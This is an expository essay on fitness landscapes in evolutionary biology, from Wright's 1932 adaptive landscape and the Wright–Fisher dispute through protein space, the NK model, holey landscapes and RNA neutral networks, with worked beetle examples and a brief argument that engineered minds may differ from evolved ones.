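# Fitness landscapes, Design Space and the Library of Mendel: picturing the organisms and minds that never existed

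## The idea of a space of possible organisms

A space of possible organisms is an imaginary arrangement of all the organisms, or all the genetic sequences, that could exist under some stated rule, with similar ones placed close together. Species that have lived occupy some of its points, and the rest are empty. The idea entered biology in 1932, when the American geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolving populations as climbers on a landscape whose height stood for reproductive success. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson extended the picture from genes to bodily form in 1944. Erwin's *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution* (2017) recounts how biologists have since often interpreted evolution as a search through possibilities that already existed. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Dennett imagined a Library of Mendel that holds every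 DNA sequence up to a fixed length, and used it to ask which organisms are possible. Writers on artificial intelligence later applied the same picture to minds.

An organism's genotype is its genetic sequence, and its phenotype is the body and behaviour that develop from that sequence. A mutation changes the sequence, in the simplest case by replacing one letter with another. Survival and breeding depend on the phenotype, but as Fontana explains in *The Topology of the Possible*, a heritable change of body usually begins with a mutation. Development then turns the new sequence into a new body. The genotype-phenotype map is the rule that assigns a phenotype to each genotype.

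In its simplest form, fitness is the number of fertile offspring one genotype produces relative to another. In *Landscapes and Effective Fitness*, Stadler and Stephens list factors that contribute to that number, including the chance of surviving to breeding age and success in finding mates.

### Eight genotypes on a cube

An imaginary beetle varies at only three genes, each with two variants, 0 and 1. The first gene makes the wing cases dull (0) or bright (1). The second makes the jaws small (0) or large (1). The third leaves the blood ordinary (0) or adds a foul-tasting chemical (1). Three digits describe any beetle's genotype, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible genotypes.

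Each gene supplies one dimension, an independent direction in which a genotype can vary, so the eight genotypes fit on the corners of a cube. Two genotypes are neighbours, joined by an edge of the cube, if a single mutation turns one into the other. Each genotype has three neighbours. The distance between two genotypes is the smallest number of mutations that turns one into the other, which is also the number of digits in which they differ. The genotype 000 is one mutation away from 100 and three away from 111, which is at the opposite corner.

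Now suppose that the eight kinds of beetle leave these average numbers of fertile offspring:

| Genotype | Beetle | Offspring |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | dull, small jaws, no chemical | 10 |
| 100 | bright | 11 |
| 010 | large jaws | 12 |
| 001 | chemical | 9 |
| 110 | bright, large jaws | 13 |
| 101 | bright, chemical | 14 |
| 011 | large jaws, chemical | 15 |
| 111 | bright, large jaws, chemical | 16 |

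With a fitness value at each corner, the cube is a small fitness landscape. Brightness alone adds one offspring, large jaws alone add two, and together they add three, the sum of their separate effects. The chemical's effect depends on the beetle's other traits. Alone, it reduces the beetle's offspring by one, because making it takes energy and a predator discovers the taste only after biting. In a bright beetle it adds three offspring, since predators learn to recognise the colour and keep away. In a large-jawed beetle it also adds three, because the extra food lets the beetle make a stronger dose.

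This dependence of one gene's effect on which other genes are present is epistasis. For two genes it comes down to a single number, which *Geometry of fitness landscapes* (2021) defines as

ε = w₁₁ + w₀₀ − w₁₀ − w₀₁,

where w is fitness and the two digits give the variants of the two genes. For colour and jaws, in beetles without the chemical, ε = 13 + 10 − 11 − 12 = 0. For colour and chemical, in beetles with small jaws, ε = 14 + 10 − 11 − 9 = 4. Zero means that the effects add up, and any other value means that they do not. Real cases can be more extreme than the beetle's. Two mutations with no significant effect separately can be highly advantageous or highly harmful in combination, and *Evolutionary Accessibility of Mutational Pathways* gives the evolution of resistance in pathogens as a well-known example of such interactions.

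Epistasis matters because it blocks some routes. A population of 000 beetles could acquire the three mutations in six different orders, and each order is a path along three edges of the cube. The two paths that begin with the chemical lower fitness at the first step, and selection would tend to remove the mutant before a second mutation could make up the loss. Fitness rises at every step of the other four. *Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes* (2019) shows a cube that also has four open paths out of six.

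With other numbers in the table, the cube could have several peaks, which are genotypes fitter than all their neighbours. Two neighbours cannot both be peaks, so a cube can have at most four, on alternate corners. *Geometry of fitness landscapes* shows cubes with three and with four. Any single mutation makes a population on a lower peak less fit, even if a fitter genotype is only two mutations away. Biologists have measured landscapes of this kind in real organisms. *Epistasis and Shapes of Fitness Landscapes* analyses a system of three genes with two variants each in HIV, and *Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes* uses an eight-gene landscape, with 256 combinations, for the mould *Aspergillus niger*.

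### How the number of combinations grows

A fourth gene doubles the beetle's possibilities to sixteen. Nobody can visualise the four-dimensional figure that holds them, but it is easy to draw on paper as two cubes, one for each variant of the new gene, with matching corners joined. In general, L genes with two variants each give 2^L genotypes, which are the corners of a hypercube. Ten genes give 1,024 genotypes, twenty give more than a million, and a hundred give about 10³⁰.

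DNA has four letters, so a stretch of L letters has 4^L possible sequences. A length of 100 letters, which Fontana calls "not very long for biological molecules", allows about 10⁶⁰ sequences. Dennett cites Stephen Hawking's figure of about 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable region of the universe. The number of possible DNA sequences exceeds that figure at a length of 133 letters, and the human genome has about three billion letters.

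The number of neighbours grows far more slowly. A sequence of a hundred letters has only 300, because each position can change to three other letters. Maynard Smith (1970), in *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space*, made the same calculation for proteins, which are chains of amino acids. There are twenty kinds of amino acid, so a protein of a hundred amino acids has 19 × 100 = 1,900 neighbours, in a space of about 10¹³⁰ sequences. The genetic code puts only about a thousand of those neighbours within reach of a single DNA mutation. Each added position multiplies the number of points, but it adds only a fixed number of neighbours and increases the greatest distance by one step. No DNA sequence of a hundred letters is more than a hundred mutations from any other. But a lineage that mutated at random would have almost no chance of finding a particular sequence in any realistic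 time, because as it gets closer, the mutations that lead away from the target come to outnumber those that lead towards it. At ten letters from the target, only 10 of the 300 possible mutations bring the sequence closer, while 270 take it farther away.

### What makes a collection a space

Stadler, in *Fitness Landscapes*, names three ingredients of a landscape: a set of configurations (here, all possible genotypes), a notion of which ones are near or accessible to which, and a function that gives each one a value. The first two make a space, and the function turns that space into a landscape. Anyone who draws a landscape therefore has to choose what counts as a point, what counts as a step, and what to measure at each point.

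Points can also represent populations or body forms. In some of Wright's diagrams a point is a combination of genes, and in others it is a whole population described by its gene frequencies. *Landscapes, surfaces, and morphospaces* (2012) argues that the two kinds of diagram cannot refer to the same thing. In a morphospace, a point is a body form, described without reference to genes, and the axes are measurements or growth parameters. The palaeontologist David Raup found in 1966 that three numbers were enough to describe the coiling of shells, so he could place every theoretical shell inside a three-dimensional cube, as Solé relates in *Morphospaces, the Possible, and the Actual*.

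How close two points are depends on which changes count as a single step. If single-letter replacements are the only steps, all sequences of the same length have the same number of neighbours. Stadler points out that this regularity disappears once insertions and deletions also count as steps. Recombination, the mixing of genes from two parents, does not fit a diagram in which lines connect pairs of genotypes, because the offspring depends on two starting genotypes.

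The difficulty is greater for phenotypes, because mutations don't act on them directly. Stadler, Stadler and colleagues (2001), in *The Topology of the Possible*, studied this problem in RNA, a chemical relative of DNA whose single strand folds back on itself where matching letters pair up. The sequence serves as a genotype and the folded shape as a very simple phenotype. To measure how accessible shape B is from shape A, they take all the sequences that don't fold into A but are one mutation away from one that does, and calculate what fraction of them fold into B. The result can differ sharply from the accessibility of A from B. For example, if B is A with one extra paired stretch, gaining the stretch takes about three adjacent pairs at once, since fewer would not stabilize the fold enough to offset the destabilizing loop that forms with them. Only a tiny fraction of A's sequences are a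 single mutation short of that. Losing the stretch is easy, because in most of B's sequences it is barely stable and breaking one pair undoes it. Accessibility, the ease of reaching a point from a given starting point by given means, can therefore depend on direction, unlike ordinary distance.

Fitness is the usual thing to measure, but it is not always a fixed property of a genotype. Stadler would keep the term "fitness landscape" for cases where fitness belongs to the type itself and stays roughly constant over time. The beetle does not meet this condition, because bright colour protects a foul-tasting beetle only if predators have already met others like it. The 14 in the table would rise or fall with the number of such beetles, and the landscape would change shape as the population moved across it.

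### Possible, reachable and actual

The word "possible" has so far covered several different things. Dennett distinguishes logical, physical, biological and historical possibility. For the argument below it is enough to merge the last two into a single notion of reachability and to set actual organisms beside the rest:

- A logically possible organism is one that somebody can describe without contradiction, such as Superman, who flies faster than light.
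- A physically possible organism also breaks no law of physics, which rules out Superman but perhaps not a small horse with very large wings.
- A reachable organism is one that some lineage could arrive at from where it now stands through a series of workable ancestors, and a six-limbed mammal may fail this test because mammals descend from fish with four fins.
- An actual organism is one that lives or has lived, such as a bat.

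Dennett concedes that all these boundaries are open to dispute. In particular, he doubts that a sharp line separates changes of body plan that cannot happen from those that are only astronomically improbable.

Maynard Smith argued in *Limitations of Molecular Evolution* (1962) that a population can evolve a new protein only if a chain of single steps leads to it from a protein the population already makes, and each protein in the chain works at least as well as the one before it in some environment. In a later paper, he compared this to a word game in which the player changes one letter at a time and every intermediate must be a word, as in WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. Most four-letter English words are connected in a network of this kind, while eight-letter words form small, isolated groups.

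Maynard Smith also gave the condition for working proteins to form a network that natural selection can move through. Let N be the number of proteins one step away from a working protein, and f the fraction of them that are as good or better in some environment. The condition is that fN is greater than 1. With N at about 1,000, at least one neighbour in a thousand has to work. The fraction of working proteins in the whole space could be far smaller, since a neighbour of a working protein is much more likely to work than a random sequence.

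### The argument from evolved organisms to engineered minds

These distinctions are enough to state a five-step argument from the size of the space to a claim about artificial minds.

1. Possible designs far outnumber the designs that have ever existed. The sheer count of sequences does not establish this, because most sequences may build nothing that lives. Richard Dawkins, whom Dennett quotes, wrote that there are "vastly more ways of being dead" than of being alive. The step requires that the workable designs, too, greatly outnumber those that organisms have had. Maynard Smith asked the corresponding question about proteins: what fraction of the functional network has evolution already explored?

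2. Which designs came to exist depended on where lineages already stood. Each new form had to arise by small changes from a form that was already alive. The zoologist Mark Ridley, in another passage that Dennett quotes, gives two reasons why a form of life may be missing: selection acted against it, or the necessary mutations never appeared. In the second case its absence is no sign that it would have failed.

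3. Living things are therefore not a representative sample of possible designs. If evolution could move freely through the space of forms for millions of years, Solé writes, one would expect organisms to fill it more or less evenly. Lineages tied to their starting points would instead leave clusters around a few ancestors, and a feature common to all known organisms might reflect shared descent and not any general need. (To call a sample representative is also to assume a probability measure, a rule that assigns a probability to each region of the space.)

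4. Engineering is not confined to the same paths. An engineer can change many parts at once, carry a project through stages at which nothing works, or abandon a design and begin again. DNA itself would permit this: all sequences are about equally stable chemically, Dennett notes, and in principle all of them could be built, including those that no chain of viable ancestors leads to.

5. Engineered minds may therefore differ greatly from evolved ones. Here the space is mind design space, the set of all possible minds, in which human minds occupy a small region. LessWrong's *Mind design space*, an entry on a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, observes that one can safely assume a great deal about a human stranger, such as familiar emotions, the standard senses and the use of language. It attributes these shared traits to the pressures under which human ancestors evolved.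 A mind that engineers arrived at by some other route need not have them.

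## Wright's adaptive landscape and what its axes mean

At the Sixth International Congress of Genetics in August 1932, Sewall Wright presented the best-known picture of the idea that a lineage's present position limits what it can become. The congress in Ithaca, New York, drew 562 people from 35 countries, as Crow (1992) recounts in *Sixty Years Ago*. Edward East, a Harvard geneticist, had invited Wright, R. A. Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane, the three founders of mathematical population genetics. Most biologists found their papers of the previous two years hard to follow. According to Pigliucci (2008), in *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes*, East feared that the audience would not grasp Wright's ideas without pictures. Wright therefore turned the argument of his long, technical 1931 paper into diagrams.

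Wright's argument grew out of his work on heredity in animals. He studied coat colour in guinea pigs, which depends on many interacting genes. He also knew from research at the US Department of Agriculture that selection for a trait such as the oil content of maize eventually stops producing gains. Plutynski, in *The Rise and Fall of the Adaptive Landscape?*, traces Wright's view of evolution to this background. Wright thought that epistasis was pervasive, so most changes to a working combination of genes would be harmful. A species could therefore get stuck with a fairly good combination even though much better ones existed.

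### The figures of 1932

Wright's first figure is a series of polyhedra built like the beetle cube. The largest has 32 corners, for five genes with two variants each. Wright noted that it already needs five dimensions, plus a sixth to show how well adapted each combination is.

Wright put the number of possible gene combinations in a species at about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ and the number of dimensions at about 9,000. Both figures assume a thousand genes, the low end of estimates at the time, with ten variants each. Each gene needs nine dimensions because each of its ten variants is a single mutation from the other nine, just as three equidistant points need two dimensions and four need three. Wright concluded that a population occupies only "an infinitesimal portion of the field of possible gene combinations".

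Wright's famous second figure looks like a contour map, with plus signs on the peaks, minus signs in the valleys and no labels on its two axes. Wright explained in 1988 that he had imagined the genotypes "packed, side by side", each surrounded by those that differ from it in one gene. No flat map can show this, because each genotype in Wright's full field has 9,000 such neighbours, while a square on a chessboard touches at most eight others. Pigliucci adds that the genotypes are separate points rather than a continuous surface, so the lines drawn across them are not real contours.

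Wright was nevertheless certain that the real field has a huge number of peaks. He estimated 10⁸⁰⁰, as Skipper and Dietrich (2012) report in *Sewall Wright's Adaptive Landscape*. Selection would take a species up the nearest peak and hold it there. "The problem of evolution as I see it", he wrote, was to find a mechanism by which a species could "continually find its way from lower to higher peaks".

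Wright then gave graphs, based on the mathematics of 1931, of how common gene variants become under different population sizes and rates of mutation, migration and selection. His last landscape diagram shows the same factors at work on the map, in six panels:

- In panel A, mutation increases or selection weakens. The population spreads out around its peak, and its average fitness falls.
- In panel B, mutation decreases or selection strengthens, and the population contracts towards the summit.
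- In panel C, the environment changes, so the peaks themselves move, and a large population slowly follows.
- In panel D, a small, closely inbred population wanders off its peak at random and eventually dies out.
- In panel E, a medium-sized population with moderate inbreeding also wanders, but has little chance of finding a new peak.
- In panel F, the species divides into many small local populations that exchange a few migrants. Wright favoured this arrangement.

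Pigliucci asks why being on a low peak should count as a problem. Selection removes organisms that are not good enough, but it need not produce the best possible design, and a species in a changing environment may struggle just to keep its position. On this view, Wright's question matters only to someone who already expects evolution to produce steady improvement. But the objection leaves open the narrower question of whether a lineage can ever move from one peak to another, if good designs lie on separate peaks.

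### The shifting balance theory

Wright's answer was the shifting balance theory, which has three phases.

1. Chance changes the genetic make-up of small local populations. When few parents breed, the variants they happen to pass on can differ noticeably from the average of their generation. This effect, genetic drift, can make a harmful variant common for a while and so take a population down from its peak.
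2. Some local population drifts to the lower slopes of a higher peak, and selection within it then favours the new combination and carries the population upwards.
3. The successful population sends out more migrants than the others. Its genes spread into neighbouring populations until the whole species has the better combination.

The division into many groups is essential because a single small population that drifts off its peak will probably die out, as in panel D. With many such populations, the species can survive the failures and needs only one success. Wright also expected selection between groups to work faster than ordinary selection within a group, because migrants supply new combinations at a much higher rate than mutation does.

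Fisher rejected the landscape on which this theory depends. Wright had described it to him in a letter in February 1931 (Dietrich and Skipper 2012, *A Shifting Terrain*). Fisher replied in May that stable peaks become fewer as the number of dimensions grows, because each additional gene adds another direction that might lead up from a supposed peak. He thought a single peak with ridges was more likely than a range of hills. In that case, mutation and selection could take even a large population to the top without drift or subdivision.

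Wright conceded that more dimensions make a continuous upward path more likely, but he still argued for multiple peaks, citing Haldane's calculation that more than one corner of a hypercube could be stable. Fisher and Wright were partly addressing different questions. Fisher's argument concerns the chance that any given combination is a peak, while Wright relied on the number of combinations. If 10⁸⁰⁰ of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations were peaks, that would be only one in 10²⁰⁰, so peaks could be extremely rare and still very numerous. How common they are depends on how strongly genes interact, which the number of dimensions does not determine.

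On another point, Wright moved closer to Fisher, who had stressed that a large population can keep evolving as its environment changes, which is the situation in panel C. By 1944 Wright was describing panels C and F together as "enormously more favorable for evolution" than panel E.

The quarrel lasted for the rest of Fisher's life, and geneticists continued it after both men were dead. Coyne, Barton and Turelli argued against the shifting balance theory in 1997. A year later, Peck, Ellner and Gould found in a simulation that the process could work. Pigliucci reports both studies and considers the question open, but he notes that one of the best-known supposed examples, the blue and white flowers of a Mojave Desert plant, had recently become much less convincing. Crow (1994), in *Sewall Wright*, calls the theory controversial and very influential.

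The first phase is the weakest part. Plutynski reports theoretical results showing that drift rarely takes a population across a valley, even if the population is very small and the valley fairly shallow. The expected wait grows exponentially with the product of population size and valley depth, so doubling the population size would raise an exponential factor of a thousand to a million. Very small populations could cross sooner, but they are more likely to go extinct first. These results count against drift as a common way off a peak, but they do not show that lineages are trapped, which would be true only if Wright was also right about the valleys.

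### Three landscapes under one name

A point on the landscape represented a population in Wright's letter to Fisher, a genotype in his congress paper, and a body form in Simpson's work. These are three different things, as a beetle with just two genes can illustrate.

Suppose both genes affect jaw length and, as before, every beetle carries one copy of each. A beetle with variant 0 of both genes has jaws five millimetres long, and each variant 1 adds a millimetre. Short jaws are good for eating soft fruit and long jaws for eating snails, but medium jaws are poor for both. Beetles with genotype 00 have 10 offspring on average, those with 01 or 10 have 6, and those with 11 have 12.

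If each point is a genotype, this landscape has only four points, the corners of a square, and two of them, 00 and 11, are peaks. Nothing lies between the corners, because a beetle either has a given mutation or lacks it. A lineage that goes from 00 to 11 one mutation at a time has to pass through a genotype that leaves six offspring.

**Points as gene frequencies.** Let p be the fraction of beetles in a population that have variant 1 of the first gene, and q the same fraction for the second gene. Each point of the square, including its interior, now stands for a possible population, and the height is the population's mean fitness. If the two genes combine at random, the mean number of offspring is

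W = 10(1 − p)(1 − q) + 6p(1 − q) + 6(1 − p)q + 12pq = 10 − 4p − 4q + 10pq.

This is a smooth surface with peaks at two opposite corners and a saddle between them at p = q = 0.4, where mean fitness is 8.4. A population can cross from one peak to the other without its mean fitness falling to 6, because even at the saddle about half of its beetles are 00 or 11. If drift carries both frequencies past 0.4, selection will raise them the rest of the way.

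The formula works only if the genes combine at random. In a population at p = q = 0.5, random combination gives a mean of 8.5. If half of the beetles are instead 00 and half are 11, the mean is 11. If half are 10 and half are 01, the mean is 6. All three populations have the same gene frequencies and so belong at the same point, but they have different heights.

**Points as phenotypes.** The horizontal axis is now jaw length in millimetres. Genotypes 10 and 01, two mutations apart on the square, both give six-millimetre jaws, so they become a single point. A well-fed beetle with 6.4-millimetre jaws also has a place on the axis, although no genotype corresponds to that length. Translating between this landscape and the first one requires knowing what each gene does to the jaw, and for most real traits nobody knows the genotype-phenotype map in that detail.

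In 1960, Richard Lewontin and M. J. D. White calculated a gene-frequency surface from data on the grasshopper *Moraba scurra*. Some of its chromosomes contain a segment that is reversed end to end, and the two axes showed the frequencies of two such chromosome types. Lewontin and White estimated how well each combination survived by comparing the number of grasshoppers found with the number expected. They then calculated mean fitness at 441 points and drew contours through them. The real populations were on saddles, even though selection should move a population off a saddle. Dietrich and Skipper report that a later recalculation put the same populations on peaks, so the shape of the surface depended on the method of calculation, even with labelled axes and real measurements.

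Simpson studied fossils, so he had no genes to work with. In 1944 he used the landscape to explain how horses that browsed on leaves gave rise to horses that grazed on grass. He placed browsing and grazing on separate peaks, with only the browsing peak occupied at first. As horses grew larger, their tooth crowns became taller and the two peaks moved closer together, until some animals were in the saddle between them. From there selection took them quickly up the steeper grazing peak, which would explain why grazers appear rather suddenly in the fossil record. In this account the horses did not have to drift across a fixed valley, because the peaks themselves moved.

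Wright did not object to the change. In 1988 he called the choice between genotypes and phenotypes "practically irrelevant" to a pictorial representation of evolution. Pigliucci finds this hard to understand, since one version is a set of separate genotypes and the other a continuous space of measurements. The beetle example supports him. A lineage's distance from the next peak is two mutations in the genotype version and two millimetres in the phenotype version, and converting between them requires knowing which phenotype each genotype produces.

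Theodosius Dobzhansky spread the picture more widely than anyone else. His *Genetics and the Origin of Species* (1937) relied on Wright's non-mathematical paper and reprinted the diagrams. Dobzhansky later placed whole species on the peaks, with empty valleys between them, which gave the points yet another meaning.

### Provine's charge and the defence of the diagram

In 1986 William Provine, Wright's biographer, argued that the genotype version of the diagram produces no continuous surface, because its axes have no units and nothing determines where a combination of genes belongs along them. He called such diagrams "meaningless". He also argued that the genotype and gene-frequency versions were "mathematically wholly incompatible and incommensurable" (quoted in Khan 2008, *Notes on Sewall Wright*). Khan thinks the criticism is overstated.

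The first charge is correct for the contour map, but the second is too strong. For the two-gene beetle, the formula for W turns genotype fitnesses into a surface of mean fitness, and the heights at the corners of that surface are the genotype fitnesses. The philosopher Michael Ruse argued similarly in 1996 that averaging over the gene combinations gives the mean fitness of the population. But the averaging requires a rule for how genes combine, and for Wright's imagined species the sum would have 10¹⁰⁰⁰ terms. Plutynski also accepts the translation for one or two genes, but says that it becomes much harder with more.

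Ruse also compared the genotypes to the dots of a printed photograph, which merge into a continuous image when seen from a distance. The comparison fails in one respect, because genotypes don't have definite positions on Wright's map the way dots do on a page. Skipper, in *The Heuristic Role of Sewall Wright's 1932 Adaptive Landscape Diagram*, objects that Ruse never showed how a continuous surface could result.

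Wright answered Provine in 1988, the year he died, by saying that Provine had mistaken a metaphor for a mathematical model. Provine, however, had reported that Wright accepted his criticisms, and Skipper finds Wright's responses confusing. Skipper and Dietrich build on Wright's answer to defend the diagram as a heuristic, an aid to inquiry that works often but not always. They argue that biologists use it to compare models of evolution by drawing a surface, placing a model population on it, and asking whether the population could reach the highest peak. Wright's six panels of 1932 are six such trials, and only the population in panel F reaches the highest peak. Later critics of Wright ran the same kind of trial on surfaces of their own. Skipper and Dietrich therefore see no reason to replace the diagram with computer models, as Jonathan Kaplan proposes.

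Skipper and Dietrich's defence is limited because the result of each trial depends on the surface. Only the shifting balance succeeds on Wright's hilly surface, while selection and mutation are enough on Fisher's single peak. The diagram can help a biologist see what a model implies on a given surface, but it is not evidence that real surfaces have that shape. They also doubt the value of Wright's own use of the diagram.

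Plutynski describes how the landscape picture misled biologists studying the origin of species. In 1954 the zoologist Ernst Mayr proposed that new species often arise when a few individuals colonise an island or another new habitat. Dobzhansky had already put species on separate peaks, and biologists came to assume that a population had to cross a valley to become a new species. Much of the research on speciation from the 1960s to the 1980s assumed that explaining peak shifts would also explain how Mayr's colonists became new species. Theoretical work then suggested that drift was very unlikely to carry a population across a valley. It also raised doubt about whether the valleys existed, since a surface that is hilly in two dimensions need not be hilly in thousands.

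## Fitness landscapes with thousands of dimensions

A genotype in Wright's field has 9,000 neighbours, and a lineage can keep moving if just one of them is at least as fit as its current genotype. Genotypes that look like isolated hilltops on a map with two axes may be connected in directions that the map leaves out. Whether they are connected depends on how common fit genotypes are and how they are arranged.

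### Protein space

Maynard Smith proposed his protein space in reply to a calculation Frank Salisbury published in 1969. Salisbury pointed out that possible amino-acid sequences outnumber, by many orders of magnitude, all the proteins that could have existed on Earth. He concluded that a working protein had almost no chance of arising by mutation, so natural selection would have nothing to act on. Maynard Smith answered with his word game, in which the search for each new word covers only the neighbours of the last one.

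His condition for a connected network, more than one working neighbour per protein (fN > 1), resembles the condition for a chain reaction. If each protein leads to fewer than one new protein on average, the chain soon dies out. If each leads to two, ten steps reach about a thousand proteins, and the number keeps growing until the routes start to overlap.

Some working proteins may still lie outside the network. Maynard Smith compared them to the words ALSO and ALTO, which belong to a small group of four-letter words cut off from the rest. He left open whether all existing proteins belong to one network, and what fraction of useful proteins evolution cannot reach. He also asked whether evolution had ever passed through a sequence that did not work. This might happen if an organism had a spare copy of a gene, which could change freely while the original kept working.

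### Kauffman's NK model

In protein space a sequence either works or fails. The NK model, which Stuart Kauffman developed in the 1980s, gives each genotype a graded fitness and lets the modeller choose how much epistasis there is. It has N genes, and each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own variant and on the variants of K other genes. The contributions are random numbers. Fitness is their average, which Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, write as

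F(x) = (1/N) × [F₁(x) + F₂(x) + … + F_N(x)],

where x is the genotype and Fᵢ(x) is the contribution of gene i.

If K = 0, each gene has a better variant regardless of the other genes. A lineage can improve the genes one at a time, in any order, and always reach the landscape's only peak.

Now take three genes and K = 1. The second gene affects the first, the third affects the second, and the first affects the third. Suppose the random draw gives these contributions:

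| Gene | Own variant 0, other gene 0 | Own 0, other 1 | Own 1, other 0 | Own 1, other 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The fitness of 000 is (0.6 + 0.7 + 0.5)/3 = 0.60. Mutating the first gene lowers both its own contribution and the third gene's to 0.3, so 100 has a fitness of 0.43. The other two neighbours of 000 both have 0.33, so 000 is a peak. The genotype 111 is a second, higher peak, with a fitness of 0.80, while its neighbours have 0.53, 0.40 and 0.37. A lineage at 000 cannot reach 111 by uphill steps.

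With K = 2, every mutation changes all three contributions, so a genotype's fitness is independent of its neighbours' fitnesses. Each genotype is as likely as any of its three neighbours to be the fittest of the four, so it has a one-in-four chance of being a peak, and the cube has 8/4 = 2 peaks on average. In general, when fitnesses are independent, the expected number of peaks is 2^N/(N + 1). For twenty genes, this is about 50,000 peaks among a million genotypes.

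The formula helps to test Fisher's objection to Wright that extra dimensions leave few true peaks. It shows that adding dimensions does not by itself get rid of peaks. With independent fitnesses and Wright's 9,000 directions, the chance that a genotype is a peak is one in 9,001. A field of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ genotypes would then have about 10⁹⁹⁶ peaks, far more than even Wright's estimate of 10⁸⁰⁰. There are so many because a genotype with exceptionally high fitness is likely to beat all its neighbours at once. If each direction were instead a separate coin toss between up and down, all 9,000 would lead down only once in about 10²⁷⁰⁹ cases, and the field would probably contain no peak at all.

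### Holey landscapes

Extra dimensions can, however, provide ways around a valley. Michael Conrad described such detours in 1990, and Pigliucci treats his "extra-dimensional bypasses" as a link between Wright's landscape and later models. The beetle with two jaw genes is an example. Genotype 00 leaves 10 offspring, 11 leaves 12, and both intermediates leave 6, so the beetle seems trapped at 00. Suppose a third gene can supply a gut enzyme for digesting leaves, which medium jaws cut well. With the enzyme, beetles with short, medium and long jaws leave 10.5, 11 and 11.5 offspring. A lineage can now gain the enzyme, lengthen its jaws in two steps, and then lose the enzyme, which uses energy and is of little use to a snail-eater. This route takes four mutations instead of two, but the number of offspring rises at every step, from 10 to 10.5, 11, 11.5 and 12.

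Sergey Gavrilets asked in the 1990s how common such connections would be in a space with very many dimensions. In the simplest version of his "holey" landscape, each genotype is viable with probability P and otherwise dead, and all viable genotypes are equally fit, so the landscape has holes but no peaks. If each genotype has n neighbours, a viable one has nP viable neighbours on average. When nP is below 1, the viable genotypes form small, separate clusters. When it is above 1, most of the clusters merge into one network that extends across the whole space. The threshold, P = 1/n, is the same as Maynard Smith's condition, applied here to viable genotypes scattered at random.

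With Wright's 9,000 neighbours, the threshold is about 0.011 per cent. If one genotype in 4,500 is viable, which is twice the threshold, the standard calculation for random networks puts about 80 per cent of viable genotypes in a single network, although about one in seven viable genotypes has no viable neighbour. On a flat map divided into squares that each touch four others, about 59 per cent of the squares must be open before they join up across the map. The one-over-n rule fails there because routes often lead back to squares already visited.

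Similar reasoning applies to graded fitness. If fitness values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, any band of values wider than 1/9,000 contains enough genotypes to form its own large network. A landscape with 10⁹⁹⁶ peaks therefore also has ridges at every height, along which fitness never varies by more than about 0.0002. A lineage that only went uphill would soon get stuck on this landscape, but one that tolerated tiny losses could travel a long way. The size of loss a lineage can tolerate depends on its population size. Selection has little effect on a difference of 0.0002 in a population of a thousand, but it is effective in a population of 100 million bacteria.

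Random scatter is a strong assumption, and it could make viable genotypes seem either less connected or more connected than they are. Viable genotypes tend to have viable neighbours, so real networks can form even if the overall share of viable genotypes is far below 1/n. But viable genotypes may also fall into two dense groups with different requirements and no bridge between them, which can't be detected from the overall share. The model also leaves out time, so a network can connect two genotypes by a route that no lineage would complete in the history of life.

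### Neutral networks

RNA chemistry explains why viable genotypes cluster. In a folded strand, G pairs with C, A with U, and, more weakly, G with U. A G–C pair can mutate to G–U and then to A–U, one letter at a time, and the two positions can pair at every stage. Many letters in unpaired stretches can also change without affecting the fold. As a result, many sequences fold into the same shape, and many of these form a neutral network, a connected set of genotypes with the same phenotype or nearly equal fitness. A population can drift across such a network without loss of fitness.

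RNA of L letters has 4^L possible sequences but only about 1.76^L shapes. At thirty letters, this gives roughly 10¹⁸ sequences and 23 million shapes, an average of about fifty billion sequences per shape, although some shapes have far more than others.

Organisms need to withstand mutations, but they also need mutations that produce something new. Andreas Wagner, an evolutionary biologist in Zurich, used RNA to address this apparent paradox. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, give the definitions Wagner set out in 2008. The robustness of a genotype is the fraction of its neighbours that have the same phenotype, and its evolvability is the number of different phenotypes among its neighbours. For a single genotype the two tend to conflict, because a neighbour with the same phenotype adds no new one. A phenotype as a whole can be both robust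 and evolvable, because a robust phenotype tends to have a large neutral network, and different parts of that network border on different phenotypes. A thirty-letter sequence has only 90 neighbours, but a population that drifts along the network gets a different set of 90 at every step.

*Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps* connects these networks to the number of peaks. If fitness is random with respect to phenotype, the expected ruggedness depends on how large the neutral networks are and how many other phenotypes each one borders. As in the NK argument, a network that borders e other phenotypes is a peak only if its phenotype is the fittest of the e + 1, so its chance is 1/(e + 1). A network that borders a thousand other phenotypes will rarely be a peak.

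Experiments on ribozymes, RNA molecules that speed up chemical reactions, offer some support for the idea that neutral networks ease movement. *Experimental exploration of a ribozyme neutral network* found that the network between two ribozymes was smoother than the surrounding region of sequence space.

Greenbury, Louis and Ahnert (2022) tested how much neutral networks help a lineage reach a distant phenotype. They used computer models of folding RNA, folding proteins and self-assembling tiles. In each model they gave the phenotypes random fitnesses, chose a starting phenotype and a target at random, and made the target the fittest. They searched for a path of single mutations from start to target along which fitness never fell. Navigability, which they defined as the average probability that such a path exists, was above 0.6 in every model except two of the protein models, where it was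 at most 0.013. In those two, most sequences had no stable fold and the neutral networks were small.

Greenbury and colleagues then removed the suspected causes one at a time. Swapping phenotypes between random genotypes broke up the neutral networks, and navigability fell to 0.38 in twelve-letter RNA and from 0.67 to zero in one of the protein models. Navigability also dropped steeply when only a few positions could mutate, so high dimensionality and clustering both mattered. For shapes that occur in natural RNAs of 20 to 40 letters, a path nearly always existed, though some searches of the longer sequences ran out of computing time.

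Even when a path exists, a population may not find it. In one set of simulations with many mutants present at once, populations followed such a path to the target about 30 per cent of the time for sequences of twenty letters and almost never for sequences of forty. When similar shapes had similar fitness, every completed run succeeded. The result is therefore less general than the phrase "fitness valleys are rare" suggests, because how easily populations reached the target depended on fitness changing gradually with shape.

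### Measured landscapes

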